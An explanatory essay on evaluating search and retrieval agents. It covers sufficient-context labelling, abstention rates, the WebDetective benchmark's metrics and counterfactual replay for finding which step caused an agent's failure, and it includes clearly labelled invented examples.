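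Text is insufficient for answering a question if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

Context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false. A page that names the wrong chancellor is sufficient context, although Sun and colleagues would class it as bad evidence in their four-case classification. An evaluator who has a reference answer should therefore record both whether the context was sufficient and whether it was correct.

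Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, matched 93% of the labels, while a program that searched for the reference answer matched 81%. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

They then sorted the answers of four models from 2024 by whether the context was sufficient. With sufficient context, the larger models were mostly right, and when they failed they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With insufficient context, leading models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly but gave many wrong answers. Some correct answers came from memory and others from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the context supplied one missing link and the rest came from the model's memory.

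An agent that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose the answers it would have gotten right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised accuracy by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model.

They also found that retrieved text made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since the text often supplied the answer. Gemini's 100% rate without retrieval is probably due to the wording of the prompt, because the model must have known some of the answers.

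These models are long out of date, but a later test found the same tendency to answer too readily. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models each question twice, once with the key evidence and once with that evidence altered or removed, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the result. They tested 39 open-weight models, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Of these, 34 answered when the evidence was altered or removed more often than they abstained when it was intact.

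| Model | Answered without the key evidence | Abstained despite having it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Of the 12 Qwen models tested with and without reasoning, 10 were more likely to answer without evidence when they reasoned. The test required answers based strictly on the context, so a correct answer from memory counted as an error. Some of the increase may therefore come from models recalling more when they reason, which would be useful in a service that accepts correct answers from any source.

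*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with small models, telling the model to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A misleading page still meets the definition of sufficient context because it supports a plausible answer, so checking for sufficient context can't replace checking whether the source is right.

### WebDetective

Joren and colleagues gave the models the documents, whereas a search agent has to find its own. In *Demystifying Deep Search*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built WebDetective, a test that measures finding evidence separately from using it.

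Many search questions reveal the steps to the answer. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" lists every step, and BrowseComp questions include details about the target that an agent can use to narrow the search. In WebDetective, the question is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The agent has to discover that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

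The agent searches a controlled copy of Wikipedia. The program hides each name on the route until the agent opens the page before it, so Nicole's name becomes visible only on Chad's page. Song and colleagues built the questions from simple ones whose answer was a link on the starting page. They removed that link and found the shortest remaining route to the answer. They kept a question only if Qwen3-235B failed without the evidence, succeeded with all of it and failed when any piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 questions and kept 200.

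An agent has *sufficient knowledge* for a question if it has every fact on the reference route. For each page on the route that the agent didn't open, the evaluator asks the model directly for the missing fact, for example "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent that took another route also qualifies if an LLM judge can answer the question from the pages it visited. The search score also counts correct answers from agents that lacked some of these facts but searched and took no more steps than the reference route.

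Two further measures cover what the agent did next:

good refusal F1 = 2 × refusals without sufficient knowledge / (all refusals + all questions without sufficient knowledge)

knowledge use F1 = 2 × right answers with sufficient knowledge / (all attempted answers + all questions with sufficient knowledge).

The generation score is the average of the two, multiplied by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. Without that factor, an agent could score well by searching little and refusing nearly everything.

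OpenAI's o3-Pro had the highest accuracy of the 25 models, at 56.0%. It attempted 194 questions and correctly answered 83 of the 142 for which it had sufficient knowledge, so its knowledge use F1 was 166/336, or 49.4%. It refused six questions, including three of the 58 for which it lacked sufficient knowledge, so its good refusal F1 was 6/64, or 9.4%. Its generation score was 0.71 × (49.4% + 9.4%)/2, or 20.9%. The counts here and in the table are derived from the published percentages.

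| Model | Accuracy | Right, with sufficient knowledge | Refused, without it | Refused despite having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 83 of 142 | 3 of 58 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 88 of 158 | 2 of 42 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 75 of 148 | 13 of 52 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 41 of 145 | 2 of 55 | 4 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 18 of 109 | 58 of 91 | 66 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B gathered nearly the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-5 used it to answer twice as many questions correctly. A better search engine would do little to improve Qwen's answers to these questions. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

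Song and colleagues call o3-Pro and GPT-5 "powerful but overconfident", and Doubao "self-aware of weakness". Neither label fits the counts well. Doubao refused questions at nearly the same rate whether it had sufficient knowledge (61%) or not (64%). Refusing the 55 questions that o3-Pro answered without sufficient knowledge would have prevented 26 wrong answers but lost 29 right ones. The researchers screened the questions only against Qwen's memory, so o3-Pro may have remembered some of the answers.

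### Forgetting and being led astray

When an agent had sufficient knowledge but failed, Song and colleagues reran the model to find out why. They gave it only the question and the pages on the reference route that the agent had opened.

- **Forgetting.** The model fails again, even without the clutter of the search. It can't combine the evidence, or doesn't supply a remembered fact that it gave when asked directly.
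- **Being led astray.** The model now succeeds, so the irrelevant pages and failed queries in the original run probably caused the error.

For o3-Pro, the rates were 21.8% for forgetting and 25.4% for being led astray. The paper's formula divides by failed questions only, but the published rates match 31 and 36 out of all 142 questions with sufficient knowledge. Those 67 cases exceed the 59 failures, so o3-Pro must have answered about eight of the "forgotten" questions correctly in the original run, which makes a single rerun a noisy test.

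Averaged over all systems, forgetting was 10.35 points more common than being led astray, and Song and colleagues conclude that it is the main bottleneck. This doesn't hold for the five most accurate models, in each of which being led astray was at least as common. For GPT-5, the rates were 32.9% for being led astray and 17.7% for forgetting. Strong agents might gain more from a cleaner record of their searches than from more practice at reasoning.

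The researchers' own agent, EvidenceLoop, keeps such a record. It stores each finding with a reference to its source and checks every claim before answering. With DeepSeek-R1, it answered 50 of 200 questions correctly (25.0%), compared with 40 (20.0%) for the same model in an ordinary search loop. EvidenceLoop also ran three searchers in parallel, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

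### Two failed runs

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes two cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly without tools but not with them. In one, a wrong identifier spoiled a later calculation. In the other, every search for an obscure historical fact returned nothing, and the agent gave no answer. The details below are invented to show how the questions apply.

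Suppose that in one run, a user asks for the sum of the digits in a painting's museum number. The model correctly recalls the number as 4127, but the search returns 4187. In the other run, the user asks who designed a town's first railway station, and the model recalls the right architect.

| Question | Wrong identifier | Empty results |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an answer? | Yes, 14 | Yes, the architect's name |
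| Did the agent search? | Yes, once | Yes, with three queries |
| Did the results contain the answer? | No, they gave 4187 | No, they were empty |
| Did the agent use what it found? | Yes | It had nothing to use |
| Did it combine the facts correctly? | Yes, 4 + 1 + 8 + 7 = 20 | There was nothing to combine |
| Should it have abstained? | No, it should have checked the number again | Only if it had to cite a source |

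In the museum run, the final calculation is correct, so an evaluator who checked only the last step would find no fault. The earliest fault is in the search result. The evaluator should open the original page, because a search sub-agent may have miscopied a correct number. If the page itself is wrong, the agent still had a reason to doubt it, since it remembered a different number. The agent had more reason to trust its memory if the model often gives 4127 in repeated closed-book attempts. If it gives that number only occasionally, a second search is the safest response.

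In the station run, the search failed and the agent then abstained. Finding nothing is weak evidence against a remembered answer, especially for an obscure fact that few pages would mention. If the model names the same architect in nine of ten closed-book attempts and is usually right when it is that consistent, the agent should have given the name and said that it found no source. If the model names a different architect each time, the agent was right to abstain, and the one correct closed-book answer was luck.

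The remedies differ too. The museum run needs a rule that makes the agent check a result that conflicts with its memory. The station run needs better queries and a rule for falling back on memory, like the one Yao and colleagues used when their search agent didn't finish.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A log of one run doesn't show what would have happened if a step had gone differently, and the agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably show it either. A model may cite a page even if it would have given the same answer without it, and it may leave a conflict out of its answer, as agents with faulty tools usually did. Removing the page and running the agent again is a better test of whether the page mattered.

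Models are also poor at finding the decisive step by reading a run. *DoVer* (2025) reports that the best models named the failed step correctly less than 10% of the time on an earlier benchmark. Better prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%. The models' limitations don't fully explain the low scores, because one session can contain several separate errors and a single "correct" step may not exist.

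A fault in the log may also be harmless. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) cite a study of 150 runs in which failures to verify results were common even in successful runs. They argue that nobody should say a step caused a failure without changing that step and running the agent again.

To do this, the evaluator keeps everything before the suspect step fixed, changes that step and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a change as successful if it turns failure into success. An agent can also succeed by chance on a second try, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares the outcomes of repeated runs:

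effect of a step = success rate with the step changed − success rate with the step unchanged.

In the museum example, the evaluator could restart the agent 20 times just after the search returned 4187, and another 20 times from the same point with 4127 in its place. If the agent answers correctly twice in the first set and 17 times in the second, the replacement raises accuracy from 10% to 85%, an effect of 75 percentage points. Without the first set, the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the 85% came from trying again.

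Changing one step at a time can miss the causes of a failure when several combine. For example, an agent might read a false page and also skip its usual check of a calculation that contains an error.

| Repair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Correct the page | 20% |
| Restore the check | 10% |
| Both | 90% |

Each repair adds little or nothing alone, but together they add 80 points. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, which averages what each repair adds over every order of making them. Correcting the page adds 10 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, an average of 45. Restoring the check adds 0 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, an average of 35. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic cases with known causes.

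A replay is informative only if it reproduces the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final grade, so their effect on real agents is unknown. Still, replaying some runs without changing anything and checking whether they match the original is an easy precaution.

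Search agents add a further difficulty because pages and rankings change between runs. The evaluator can save every tool result, but an agent that receives a different result may send a new query that has no saved result. Using a fixed collection of documents avoids this. On the live web, the evaluator has to run the new queries soon after the original run and accept that some results will differ.

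Forty continuations for one suspect step are too many to run on every failure. An evaluator can instead read a few hundred logs to see which faults they suspect most often, then replay a sample of the runs with each suspected fault before working on a fix.
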